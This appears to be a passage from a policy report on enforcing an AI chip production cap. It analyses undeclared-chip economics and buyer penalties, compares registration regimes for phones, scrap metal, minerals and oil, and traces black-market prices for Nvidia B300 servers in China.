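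The $6,400 is what Nvidia pays its suppliers, so it includes the fab's profit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia pays $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging and $900 for the logic dies. Another $1,000 or so covers dies and memory lost when packaging fails, which leaves about $500 for other parts. If half of what the fab charges for dies and packaging is profit, its own cost for a complete B200 would be about $5,300.

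A secret fab might pay far more than Nvidia does for memory, though. If it paid three times the contract price, the same chip would cost it about $12,600, including the memory lost in failed packages. The range from $5,300 to $12,600 is 13 to 32 percent of a $40,000 price, and the example's $8,000 falls within it.

The fab's work is a shrinking share of a chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of component costs between early 2024 and late 2025 across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. By then, dies and packaging together made up only 28 percent.

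The dies for 100,000 B200s would take about 5,300 wafers at $17,000 each. That is less than 1 percent of the 640,000 comparable wafers that fabs worldwide made in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The high-bandwidth memory would be worth $290 million at contract prices, or 2.6 percent of that quarter's sales of such memory, so it would be harder to divert unnoticed than the wafers.

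Nvidia may also reduce the memory in each chip. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is testing versions of the Rubin Ultra with much less memory because of the shortage. If it sold them, a cheat could make more chips from the same amount of diverted memory.

Chip designers earn far more from lawful sales than fabs do, so the price of an undeclared chip would have to fall further to deter a fab than to deter a designer. Nvidia sells a B200 for $35,000, which is $28,600 more than it costs to produce, while the fab's profit on it might be $1,000. The fab would therefore still be tempted to sell undeclared chips at $13,000.

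Selling undeclared chips also lowers the price of a designer's licensed chips, because it adds to the supply. Suppose the designer sells 5 million licensed chips a year at $40,000. Epoch AI assumes a similar number, 4.5 million to 5 million, for Nvidia's Blackwell generation in its cost model. If 100,000 undeclared chips increase the supply by 2 percent and this lowers the licensed price by 1 percent, the designer loses $400 on each licensed chip, or $2 billion in all. The $3.2 billion gain in the example would still exceed that loss. But if the price of undeclared chips fell by more than 30 percent, to below $28,000, the designer would lose money even if nobody ever caught it.

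The result depends on how strongly the licensed price reacts, and it applies only to a designer with a large lawful business. A fab acting alone bears little of the loss, because it charges the designer by the wafer. The 80 percent target therefore applies mainly to fabs that act alone and to designers with few licensed sales.

### Why penalties on buyers lower the seller's price

*Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (National Research Council, 2010) explains that police can reduce drug sales by going after either dealers or users, but the first approach raises the price and the second lowers it. Action against dealers makes drugs riskier and more expensive to supply, so dealers charge more and users buy less. When police target users instead, users are less willing to buy at any given price, so both the quantity sold and the price fall.

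How much the price falls depends on both sides of the market. In one version of the drug model by Becker and colleagues, the full price to the user equals the cost of supplying the last unit plus T, the user's expected punishment and inconvenience. Let a be how much that supply cost rises with each extra unit sold, and b how much buyers' willingness to pay falls. It follows from their equations that the share of T that comes out of the seller's price is

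a / (a + b)

In the simplest form of the model, where each unit costs the same to supply, a is zero and the seller's price does not change.

Unlike drug users, lawful buyers of chips can buy a licensed product instead. They will take almost any number of undeclared chips at slightly below L − T, and none above it, so b is close to zero. A covert fab's costs would also rise steeply once it ran out of memory to divert, so a is well above zero. Nearly all of T therefore comes out of the price the fab receives, as the price formula for lawful buyers assumes, with T equal to qB + s + h.

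The lawful market therefore does much to hold down the price of undeclared chips. If governments banned AI chips outright, buyers would have no licensed price to compare with, and some would pay whatever the chips were worth to them. In a related result, Becker and colleagues find that taxing a legal good can reduce its use more than banning it, because enforcing the tax only has to make underground production less profitable than lawful production.

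Action against covert fabs would raise the price of undeclared chips mainly for buyers who cannot get licensed ones. A lawful buyer would still pay no more than L − T, even if inspectors had deterred all but one covert fab. L might rise slightly as undeclared chips disappeared from the market.

Whether fabs that escaped the inspectors would earn more in total depends on elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. For drugs, Becker and colleagues take an elasticity of about −0.5 as typical, though they warn that reliable estimates do not exist. If enforcement raises dealers' costs and prices by 10 percent, users then buy about 5 percent less and spend about 5 percent more. In general, the percentage change in spending is roughly

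(1 + e) × (percentage change in cost)

where e is the elasticity. Demand is called inelastic when e is between 0 and −1, and spending then rises with enforcement. More money goes into the illegal trade, including into bribes and ways of avoiding the police.

The same could happen among covert fabs that compete for buyers with no other source of chips. It is less likely with a single covert fab, which would already be charging as much as it could without losing too many buyers. Penalties on lawful buyers avoid the problem. In the example, they cut the fab's revenue from $4 billion to $1.3 billion, leaving it less money to bribe inspectors or pay extra for memory.

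*Would Harassing Drug Users Work?* (Lee 1993) was less optimistic about punishing buyers. In Lee's model, users who fear arrest buy drugs less often and keep larger stocks. Dealers then make fewer risky transactions, which lowers their costs and lets them supply more. Lee concluded that a shift toward harassing users in the United States probably would not lower both consumption and price.

Chip buyers might respond similarly by making a few large purchases, leaving inspectors fewer deals to discover. If this lowered the chance of catching the fab from 30 to 20 percent, and the gain was $0.5 billion, the penalty needed to deter the fab would rise from $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, still far below $10.7 billion. Lee's effect should also be weaker for chips. In his account, users stockpiled partly because the expected punishment for possession was low, whereas a registry would punish owners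 for every undeclared chip they held.

### What could push the price back up

At q = 0.25, the fab in the example gains nothing, but it would gain if governments tightened the cap. Suppose they cut the lawful supply by 20 percent. If demand has a constant elasticity of −0.5, the licensed price rises by 56 percent, from $40,000 to $62,500. Lawful buyers then raise their bids for undeclared chips by the same $22,500, and the fab gains $2.25 billion. With an elasticity of −2, the licensed price would rise only to about $44,700, and the fab would gain about $470 million. No capped chip market exists from which to estimate the true elasticity. Governments that plan to tighten a cap should therefore raise the buyer penalty first.

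One solution is to tie the penalty to the price of a licensed chip. A penalty of L/q, or four times the licensed price at q = 0.25, would be enough however high L rose, because the expected penalty alone would equal the price of a licensed chip. A fine based on what the buyer paid, by contrast, shrinks as the registry lowers the price of undeclared chips. If the fine were twice the value of the transaction, as US export rules allow, an order of 1,000 undeclared chips at $13,000 each would bring a fine of $26 million, or $26,000 per chip. If it were twice the price of licensed chips, it would be $80 million.

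Buyers who have to wait for licensed chips will also pay more for undeclared ones. If a year's delay would cost a buyer $12,000 in lost earnings, its highest bid at q = 0.25 rises from $8,000 to $20,000, and the fab gains $1.2 billion. Long waits are plausible under a cap because parts are already scarce. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, and rivals will struggle to buy capacity Nvidia has already reserved.

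The wait could be endless if governments held down the price of licensed chips and rationed them. A company that had used up its ration would compare the undeclared chip with having no chip at all, so the value of using a chip would replace L in the formula. If that value were $100,000, the expected penalty would have to reach $85,000, and B would have to be $340,000 at q = 0.25. A fine fixed in dollars would become too small as AI grew more profitable, but the loss of future licensed chips would grow with the value of the chips. A company that paid $40,000 for a rationed chip worth $100,000 to it would lose $60,000 for each chip it was denied.

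Buyers also have some control over the chance of discovery. Becker and colleagues show that drug suppliers spend more on avoiding the police when penalties rise, and chip buyers would have the same incentive. At B = $100,000, a buyer who could lower q from 0.25 to 0.15 by spending another $5,000 to hide each chip would save $10,000 in expected penalties. Its highest bid would rise to $13,000, and the fab would again gain $0.5 billion. Governments should therefore expect a larger B to lower q somewhat, unless they also make chips harder to hide.

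Finally, B would be smaller in effect for a disposable company, because it can't pay a large fine. Becker and colleagues call such offenders "judgment proof", a legal term. If the company can lose only the $40,000 chip, it would bid $23,000 at q = 0.25, and inspectors would need a 62.5 percent chance of catching it to bring its bid down to $8,000. Sanctioned and rogue buyers may not fear even seizure. Restoring the full $100,000 penalty would require a deposit of $60,000 per chip, so an honest start-up buying 1,000 licensed chips would have to set aside $60 million on top of the chips' $40 million price.

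## Have registration rules lowered the price of illicit goods in other markets?

In the example of the $40,000 chip, the price of an undeclared chip has to fall by 80 percent before a fab stops gaining from making it. Registration rules for other goods have seldom lowered prices that much. Unregistered iPhones in Pakistan sell for roughly a fifth to a third less than registered ones. Uncertified tin ore in central Africa has sold for about half the certified price. The discount on Russian oil under sanctions shrank from about 40 percent to about 10 percent in nine months. Stolen phones on the streets of London sell for 60 to 77 percent less than new ones, but much of that gap is unrelated to registration.

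Most of these figures come from shop listings, officials and the trade press. The most careful studies, of scrap metal in England and Wales, measured thefts rather than prices.

### Unregistered phones in Pakistan

Pakistani mobile networks refuse any phone that is missing from a national register, as data centers would refuse unregistered chips. The register is part of the Device Identification Registration and Blocking System, which began on December 1, 2018. According to Pakistan's tax agency, the Federal Board of Revenue, the system registers compliant phones automatically and eventually blocks the rest. Owners can register imported phones by paying a tax, which Pakistanis call the PTA tax after the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority.

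Shops in Pakistan quote separate prices for approved and unapproved phones. In July 2025, BOL News' *iPhone 16 PTA Approved vs Non-PTA Latest Prices in Pakistan* (2025) listed the iPhone 16 at 289,999 rupees unapproved and 389,999 approved, a discount of 26 percent. The iPhone 16 Pro was 379,999 rupees unapproved and 479,999 approved, a discount of 21 percent. For used iPhone 15s, ProPakistani's *Revised PTA Tax Values for Used iPhone 15 Series in Pakistan* (2026) gives an unapproved price of 100,000 to 130,000 rupees and a tax of about 46,500. If an approved phone costs the unapproved price plus the tax, the discount is 26 to 32 percent. The Express Tribune reports gaps of tens of thousands of rupees for some other flagship phones.

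These discounts look small for a phone that networks will block, probably because a buyer can make the phone lawful by paying the tax, so no seller has to accept a discount much larger than the tax. When the government raised the tax on a used iPhone 15 from 32,000 rupees in January 2026 to 46,500 in April, it also raised the largest discount a buyer could demand. A blocked phone also keeps some of its value because it still works on Wi-Fi.

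An undeclared chip could sell at a much larger discount, because a registry that enforced a cap could not admit every chip whose owner paid a fee. But if a licensed chip cost $40,000 and the registry ever offered late registration for $10,000, an undeclared chip would be worth at least $30,000 to a lawful buyer.

Some Pakistani sellers avoid the tax by getting phones registered improperly. IR Insider's *The Black Market for iPhones* describes "JV" phones, which traders bring in as baggage from the Gulf or misdescribe at customs. The seller offers to arrange the registration through unofficial means. As with Brazil's false timber credits, the paperwork is accepted for goods that do not qualify. The temptation is strong because taxes are high. A Deloitte study cited by IR Insider found that they made up more than 30 percent of the cost of owning and using a phone in Pakistan, against about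 18 percent worldwide.

Without a comparison country, the Pakistani prices can't tell us what unapproved phones would cost if networks didn't block any. But they are evidence that a large, open trade in unregistered phones can exist even when every device is checked automatically.

### Stolen phones from London

When someone in Britain reports a phone stolen, the networks block its IMEI number. The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, keeps an international block list so that operators elsewhere can refuse the phone too. But Darren Scates of the Metropolitan Police told British MPs that the list covers about 10 percent of the world's network operators, and that coverage is poor in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

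The police gave Apple and Google the numbers of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. From the answers, Scates estimated that about 75 percent of stolen phones go abroad, with 28 percent going to Algeria and another 28 percent to China or Hong Kong. The BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* gives a police estimate that 78 percent later joined foreign networks. MacRumors' *How Stolen iPhones Travel From Western Streets to Chinese Markets* (2025), which summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation, follows one iPhone 15 Pro from a London repair shop to Hong Kong and then to Huaqiangbei, a district of Shenzhen where one tower is nicknamed "the stolen iPhone building."

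Scates told the MPs that a stolen phone sells on the street for £300 to £400, while a new one costs £1,000 to £1,300. That discount of 60 to 77 percent overstates the effect of the British block, because the phone is also second-hand, the thief wants to sell quickly, and the gang that buys it has to pay for smuggling and may have to get past a lock. Nobody has measured what thieves would receive without the block.

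The final buyer of a stolen phone may pay far more than the thief receives. The Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK's largest phone theft crackdown* describes a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 phones to China in a year. The gang paid thieves up to £300 per phone, and detectives found evidence of phones selling in China for up to $5,000. That is several times the price of most new phones and can't be typical. Still, it suggests that middlemen, not foreign buyers, were getting much of the discount on stolen phones. Traders in undeclared chips might do the same.

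The low street price did not stop the thefts. Londoners reported 80,000 stolen smartphones in 2024, up from 64,000 the year before. A thief pays nothing for the phone, so even £300 is nearly all profit. A fab pays for dies and memory, so the same percentage discount would take a larger share of its profit. At a 70 percent discount, the fab in the example would sell a $40,000 chip for $12,000. After production costs of $8,000, it would keep $4,000, an eighth of what it could earn at full price.

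Activation locks disable the phone itself, so they do not depend on foreign networks. At the same hearing, Dion Price, the chief executive of the phone-security company Trustonic, said the company could lock any phone in its system within 30 seconds, anywhere in the world. He said thieves in some countries had used bulldozers to break into phone shops, but lost the incentive once Trustonic could lock phones before they reached the storeroom. His company sells the locks, and he gave no theft figures.

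The police wanted something similar for every phone. From October 2023 they asked Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to stolen phones, but by June 2025 neither had agreed. A year later, the Metropolitan Police announced in *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* that Apple had begun sharing data on stolen phones and had changed its security system worldwide. Mark Rowley, the police commissioner, says in TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference* that thieves had failed to reset "the vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks. Phone thefts in London fell by 18 percent, or about 14,000 phones, in the year to May 2026.

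Policing probably explains more of that fall than Apple's change does. Thefts had already dropped by 12 percent in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*, and officers were pursuing thieves with drones and fast electric bikes. In the first five months of 2026, thefts fell by 46 percent in Westminster, where policing was heaviest. London had 6,700 fewer thefts in total, 4,500 of them in Westminster, which implies a drop of only about 10 percent in the rest of the city. Apple's lock applies worldwide, so it should have discouraged thieves in every borough.

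Even a phone that nobody can unlock has some value as parts. Katarina Zotovic, a forensic analyst, told the MPs that Apple now ties components to the owner's account, but that they still work less well in another phone. Locked AI chips would also keep some resale value if salvagers could remove the expensive memory undamaged.

### Scrap metal in England and Wales

Metal thieves sell to scrap dealers, and in 2012 the British authorities began to make those sales harder. Under Operation Tornado, participating dealers asked for identification at every cash sale and kept copies for a year. The police started the operation in northeast England in January and extended it region by region until September. In December the government banned dealers from paying cash. The Scrap Metal Dealers Act, in force from October 2013, required every dealer to get a license and verify every seller's identity.

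The theory behind these rules resembles the case for a chip registry. The criminologist Ronald Clarke had argued that how much thieves steal depends mainly on how easily they can sell the goods. But metal prices also fell after peaking in 2011, so simply comparing thefts before and after the rules would have overstated their effect.

In *An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft*, a study for the Home Office, Morgan, Hoare and Byron (2015) tried to separate the effect of the rules from other causes. They used thefts recorded by electricity and telephone networks, which are only about 6 percent of all metal thefts but include many of the costliest. These fell by about half, from an average of 47 per region per month before the rules to 24 afterward. The rules started on different dates in different regions, which helped the researchers adjust for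 copper prices, other kinds of theft and existing trends. After these adjustments, the rules could explain a drop of about 14 thefts per region per month, or about 30 percent.

Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues (2020), in *Prices, Policing and Policy*, criticized that study for not separating the effects of Operation Tornado from those of the later Act. They ended their own comparison in August 2012, when 33 police areas had begun the identity checks and 10 had not. In railway police records, monthly thefts per 10,000 people fell from 0.032 to 0.020 in the areas with checks and from 0.028 to 0.027 in the others. The difference is equivalent to a 35 percent reduction. It became slightly smaller and statistically weaker when the researchers allowed each area its own trend, but thefts in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2012, which makes the result fairly convincing.

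Neither study recorded what thieves were paid. But Kirchmaier and colleagues also estimated how thefts respond to scrap prices, using world metal prices to rule out purely British causes. A 1 percent rise in the scrap price led to between 1 and 1.9 percent more thefts in England and Wales. If the response has a constant elasticity e, a price cut of x reduces thefts by

1 − (1 − x)^e

The identity checks reduced theft by 35 percent, about as much as a 20 to 35 percent fall in the scrap price would have. The lower figure assumes that the elasticity of theft with respect to the scrap price is 1.9, and the higher figure assumes that it is 1. The price thieves received may have fallen by less, because the checks also made arrest more likely.

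The same estimates support the idea that a lower resale price can deter a producer, since metal thieves clearly responded to price. But thousands of thieves each make small decisions, while a fab would make one large decision after months of planning, so it might ignore a 20 percent fall in the resale price and give up entirely if the fall were 80 percent.

The 2013 Act also made thefts rise much less when metal prices rose. A chip registry with the same effect would keep the reward for cheating on a cap from rising in step with the price of licensed chips.

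The Act seems to have reduced dealers' turnover by around 20 percent compared with pawnshops and other waste businesses, and their profit margins by 2.3 percentage points. Kirchmaier and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline came from lost trade in stolen metal and how much from paperwork that put off honest sellers.

The drop in thefts lasted. The Home Office's *Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 Post Implementation Review* (2022) counts 62,075 metal thefts in the year to March 2013 and 15,947 in the year to March 2020. Burglary fell by less than a quarter over the same years, and robbery rose. The review does not adjust for metal prices or credit the whole fall to the Act. On the railways, however, recorded thefts of cable and other infrastructure fell from 488 to 77 by 2017 and then rose to 691 in 2020. Barnet Post's *Significantly fewer metal thefts recorded in London* (2025) reports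 a record low in metal thefts for England and Wales.

Scotland did not adopt the rules at the time, and some thieves may have moved their business there. The electricity and telephone networks recorded more thefts in Scotland in 2013, although price changes would not have predicted a rise. Railway police data show no such difference, so Morgan and colleagues treat the displacement as tentative. Moving a van full of copper across a border costs a lot relative to its value, whereas moving a $40,000 chip costs very little, so a country outside a chip registry would attract far more of the trade.

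Stolen cable also becomes unrecognizable once a dealer has melted it, so the whole system for scrap depends on a check at the moment of sale. By contrast, inspectors could still recognize an undeclared chip years after a careless or dishonest buyer had installed it.

### Tagged minerals in central Africa

Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is meant to keep armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from funding themselves through mining. It requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to disclose whether their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbors, and to investigate their suppliers. It does not forbid them to buy the minerals. Industry schemes began to tag sacks of ore at mines they had approved, to give buyers proof of origin.

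Tagged and untagged ore then sold at different prices. Mining Weekly's *Tin miners getting twice the price for certified DRC ore* quotes Peter Harrell, a US State Department official, who said in December 2013 that miners in one scheme in South Kivu earned $4 per kilogram of tin ore, compared with $2 for uncertified ore. In 2014, campaigners who supported the law put the discount on untagged tin, tantalum and tungsten ore at 30 to 60 percent. Both figures come from people who wanted the policy to succeed, and neither allows for differences in ore quality or in the mines' distance from buyers. They also don't show whether the untagged price fell or the tagged price rose, and only a fall in the untagged price would make illicit mining less profitable.

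The evidence on the quantity of trade is better. The EU Tax Observatory's *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* (2025) summarizes research by Ninon Moreau-Kastler, who found that the region's exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell by 76 percent across most trading partners. Her working paper, *No blood in my mobile* (2025), compares trade covered by the rule, which applies only to certain minerals from certain countries, with other trade. About 24 percent of the decline was only apparent, because traders had rerouted ore through opaque jurisdictions, which she calls "legal havens," and re-exported it from there. Excluding the rerouted ore, the region still lost about 58 percent of its earlier exports.

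The fall is remarkable for a rule that only required disclosure. Compliance cost the average American firm about $30,000 a year, which is trivial for most listed companies, but firms could avoid even that by buying elsewhere. Large firms with reputations to protect will evidently stop buying a doubtful good without the threat of a heavy fine if they can easily get a clean one.

Many honest miners lost their buyers as well. Critics called the result a de facto embargo on the whole region. Pact, a charity that helps governments run a tagging scheme, explains in *Plummeting commodity prices increase risk* that miners pay for the tags through levies. When world prices slumped about five years after the Act, central African producers had to pay these levies while competitors elsewhere did not. The scheme covered more than 800 mines and 60,000 small-scale miners, and Pact warned that parts of it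 might close. A chip registry could similarly harm owners of lawful second-hand chips with poor records, since cautious buyers would refuse those too.

Part of the discount on untagged ore may come from weak competition among the remaining buyers. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025) finds that conflict-mineral rules can create monopolistic bottlenecks, and that repealing the rules does not alone remove them. A miner with only one possible buyer has to accept that buyer's price. A fab with undeclared chips might also have to accept low offers if only a few buyers dared to deal with it, which would help the registry.

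Rerouting should work less well for chips. Ore rerouted through a legal haven gets new papers and looks like any other ore, especially after smelting. An undeclared chip that passed through three countries would still have no registry entry, so rerouting would help its seller only if the buyer didn't care whether it was registered.

### Oil under sanctions

Of these markets, oil has the buyers most like those for chips, since its main customers are large refining companies, many of them owned or protected by governments. There is no register of lawful barrels, but shipping documents and insurance serve some of the same purposes. On December 5, 2022, the European Union banned most imports of Russian crude by sea. The G7 countries also barred their shippers and insurers from handling cargoes bound for other countries if the oil sold for more than $60 a barrel.

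Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its main export crude, Urals, usually sold within a few dollars of Brent, the international benchmark. A large discount opened that spring, when many European companies voluntarily stopped buying it. In January 2023, just after the new rules began, Urals averaged about $49 a barrel and Brent about $83, a discount of roughly 40 percent. By October, Urals was about $82 and Brent about $90, and the discount had shrunk to around 10 percent.

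By the end of those nine months, refiners in India and China, whose governments had not joined the sanctions, were buying most of the oil and competing for it. Russia and its traders had assembled a fleet of old tankers with insurance from outside the G7. Oil-producing countries had also cut their output, which made similar grades scarce and would have narrowed the discount somewhat in any case. The prices are market averages, and there is no comparison group for separating the causes.

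The discount widened again in late 2025, to more than $20 a barrel, after the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. Large Indian refiners, which had been willing buyers, cut back at least for a time because they now risked losing access to American banks and Western customers.

Iranian crude has a narrower market, mostly small independent refineries in China that have little to fear from US sanctions because they do little business with the United States. Trade reports put its discount at around $10 a barrel during much of 2023 and only a few dollars by late 2024. By then the sanctions had been in force for six years, and buyers and sellers had learned how to work around them.

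Part of the discount on Russian oil covers transport. A cargo that once went from the Baltic to Rotterdam now has to sail to India, often on a tanker whose owner charges extra for the risk. A smuggler could carry several undeclared chips in a suitcase, so a fab would give up much less of the price for transport.

### Ways around the rules

| Good | Main restriction | Discount on the illicit good | Change in the trade | Evidence |
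|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in Pakistan | Networks block unregistered phones | 21 to 32 percent | No figures | Shop prices |
| Stolen London phones | British networks block them, most foreign ones don't | 60 to 77 percent on the street, compared with new phones | Thefts up 25 percent in 2024 | Police testimony |
| Scrap metal | Dealers identify sellers and can't pay cash | No price data; effect like a 20 to 35 percent price cut | Thefts down 30 to 35 percent | Two studies with comparison regions |
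| Tin ore | Listed companies investigate and disclose | About 50 percent | Exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten down 76 percent, partly through rerouting | An official's price figures; a trade study with a comparison group |
| Russian crude | Import ban and limits on shipping and insurance | 40 percent, then 10 percent | Most exports moved to India and China | Market prices |

Of the markets compared here, Pakistan blocks use most directly, by cutting off unregistered phones, yet its discount is among the smaller ones. The size of the discount seems to depend more on the cost of the cheapest way around the rule. In Pakistan, that is the registration tax. For a stolen phone, it is the cost of smuggling it to a country whose networks will accept it. For Russian oil, it was the cost of using a fleet of old tankers, and the discount shrank once the fleet existed. A lock that works everywhere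 would prevent such workarounds, but the evidence on phone locks so far consists of theft counts from a period of intense policing and includes no resale prices.

Sellers of undeclared chips could get around a registry by using a false entry, a hidden building, or a buyer in a country that ignores the registry. If reaching a buyer in such a country cost $3,000 per chip and the buyer would pay $40,000, the fab could still get $37,000, however severely other governments punished their own companies. The fab could get that price only as long as such buyers wanted more chips.

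The oil figures also suggest that a registry's effect on prices could fade. People can profit from the discount by finding a way around the rule, and moving each unit costs less once a fleet or smuggling route exists. Scrap metal is the encouraging exception, since thefts stayed low for years, but nearly all the convenient buyers were domestic dealers, and the authorities could inspect every one of them.

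Phones and scrap are traded mostly by individuals and small dealers, so those markets provide little evidence of how large companies and states would behave. Tin and oil are more informative. Listed companies stopped buying Congolese minerals because of a disclosure rule, while refiners in India and China bought Russian oil for years with their governments' approval. A large buyer's response seems to depend less on its size than on whether its own government, banks and customers object. But the companies that gave up Congolese tin could buy the same metal elsewhere at the world price. Under a production cap, a company that refused an undeclared chip might have to wait months for a licensed one, which would make refusing harder.

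## What have export controls done to the price of Nvidia chips?

Smuggled Nvidia chips sell for far more in China than legal ones do elsewhere, whereas unregistered phones and uncertified tin sell at a discount. A buyer in Pakistan can choose a registered iPhone instead of an unregistered one, but the United States bars exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Chinese companies bid against each other for the chips that smugglers bring in.

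A server with eight B300s, the successor to the B200, cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. In November 2026 sellers were asking roughly 20 to 22 million yuan ($3 million to $3.4 million), five or six times the US price. That month the US rule on remote access cut many Chinese companies off from chips they had been renting abroad. Over the same weeks, rents for B300s rose in China and fell elsewhere.

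### The price of a B300 server in China

Banned Nvidia chips do not always cost more in China than in the United States. In 2024, they were cheaper to rent in China, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which cites the *Financial Times*. In 2025, smugglers were selling racks of B200s for about 50 percent more than the US price, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*.

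The premium on the B300 was also small at first. A Reuters report carried in April 2026 by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, put the late-2025 price of a B300 server in China at about 4 million yuan ($570,000), when a similar server cost about $500,000 in the United States. By April the Chinese price had reached 7 million yuan ($1 million), while the US price was $550,000. Reuters's sources said the steepest rise came after March, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in the smuggling case. He has pleaded not guilty. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) argues that the arrest frightened brokers and shipping companies out of the trade. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* also blames the crackdown on smuggling.

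In June, traders told the *Financial Times* that the price had passed 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million. By then, Taiwan and Malaysia had opened their own investigations and smugglers had lost some of their routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. On August 3, 雷峰网's *B300半年涨三倍* reported that the price had tripled in half a year. The price was between 4 million and 7 million yuan in early February, so tripling would put it at 12 million to 21 million.

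The only figure from a signed contract also dates from August, when the AI company Moonshot leased 32 Super Micro servers with B300s. Documents filed with regulators in Beijing valued the servers 350 percent above the US level, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report in 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*. At a US price of $550,000, that is about $2.5 million per server.

On November 9, a week before the United States announced its new rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million on November 26. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a *South China Morning Post* report of $3 million.

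| Date | Price in China | Multiple of the US price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | 1.1 | Industry sources, in The Standard |
| April 2026 | $1 million | 1.8 | Industry sources, in The Standard |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | 2.0 | Chip traders, in Tom's Hardware |
| August 2026 | $2.5 million | 4.5 | Valuation in a lease, in 鉅亨網 |
| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Black-market price, in Downing |
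| November 26, 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Offers, in Ferreira |
| December 3, 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | Quoted price, in 方 |

The multiples use Reuters's US prices: $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 after that.

Older or less powerful chips also became more expensive, because buyers who could not get a B300 bought them instead. Between late 2025 and June 2026, the price of servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups can use to run AI models, rose from about 50,000 yuan in January to as much as 130,000.

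### Why the US price is uncertain

Reuters gives a US price of $550,000, while the *Financial Times* put the US price of Nvidia's own B300 system at about $400,000, a figure Thubron repeats in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. If $3.4 million is five to six times the US price, as Ferreira reports, the US price is $570,000 to $680,000. A $3 million server in China would cost between 4.4 and 7.5 times the US price, depending on which figure is right.

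AI servers have no public list price. 冀 (2026) explains in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* that customers request a quote for a particular combination of chips, memory, storage and networking, and that large orders have their own terms. For example, Dell agreed to sell the trading firm XTX Markets 1,680 Nvidia servers for about $549 million, or about $327,000 each, though these may not contain B300 chips.

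Prices can change even after a contract is signed, because memory costs are rising so fast. XTX had paid Dell about $5 million extra to fix the price, but Dell still asked for another $62 million to $70 million, and the two companies are now in court in Ireland. Server makers have reportedly asked other customers for 25 to 45 percent more on orders placed months earlier. A US price from April may therefore be well out of date by November.

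### Asking prices and actual sales

Apart from Moonshot's lease, the Chinese figures come from sellers' offers or from what traders and other insiders describe as the going rate. Nobody has published a count of how many servers sold for $3 million. Offers are weak evidence of what buyers pay when the seller has no stock. Resellers in Shenzhen said in early December that B300 servers had been out of stock for some time, and that customers who wanted something immediately had to take an H200, H100 or A100.

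Some offers may also be fraudulent. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers used heat guns to swap serial numbers and showed auditors replica servers. A buyer in Shenzhen could fall for the same tricks and would find it hard to complain to Nvidia or the police.

Rents give another reason to doubt that many buyers pay $3 million. At the US rate of $7.19 per chip-hour in late November, a server with eight B300s would earn about $504,000 a year if rented around the clock. Not counting electricity and repairs, it would take six years to earn back $3 million, compared with 13 months for a server that cost $550,000. Few owners would expect an AI chip to stay competitive for six years. A price of $3 million makes sense only if Chinese rents are much higher than American ones, or if the buyer has a use for the chips worth far more than the rent.

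In April, the highest rents in China were about 190,000 yuan per server per month on a one-year contract, or roughly $4.65 per chip-hour. In June, a *Financial Times* survey found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded US ones, which doesn't suggest a large gap. Moonshot's lease supports the higher prices, but its figure is a valuation rather than a sale price. The owner may have set it high so that Moonshot would owe more if it lost or damaged the servers.

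The evidence that the price had doubled by June is good, since Reuters and the *Financial Times* found this separately. The price probably rose a good deal further by November, but a typical completed sale may have been well below $3 million.

### Surplus chips after the November rule

Before the remote-access rule took effect on November 19, Chinese firms dominated the rental market in Southeast Asia, according to the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. Within a week, sellers were offering unusually many Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites three people who spoke to CNBC. One, Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule directly caused the surge and that one seller had given it as the reason for selling. The other two said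 the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies.

Cloud companies in Asia that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese firms had excess capacity and were trying to rent it to American customers, according to Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute runs a rental price index (*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, The Business Times, 2026). On his index, the rent for a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 per hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24.

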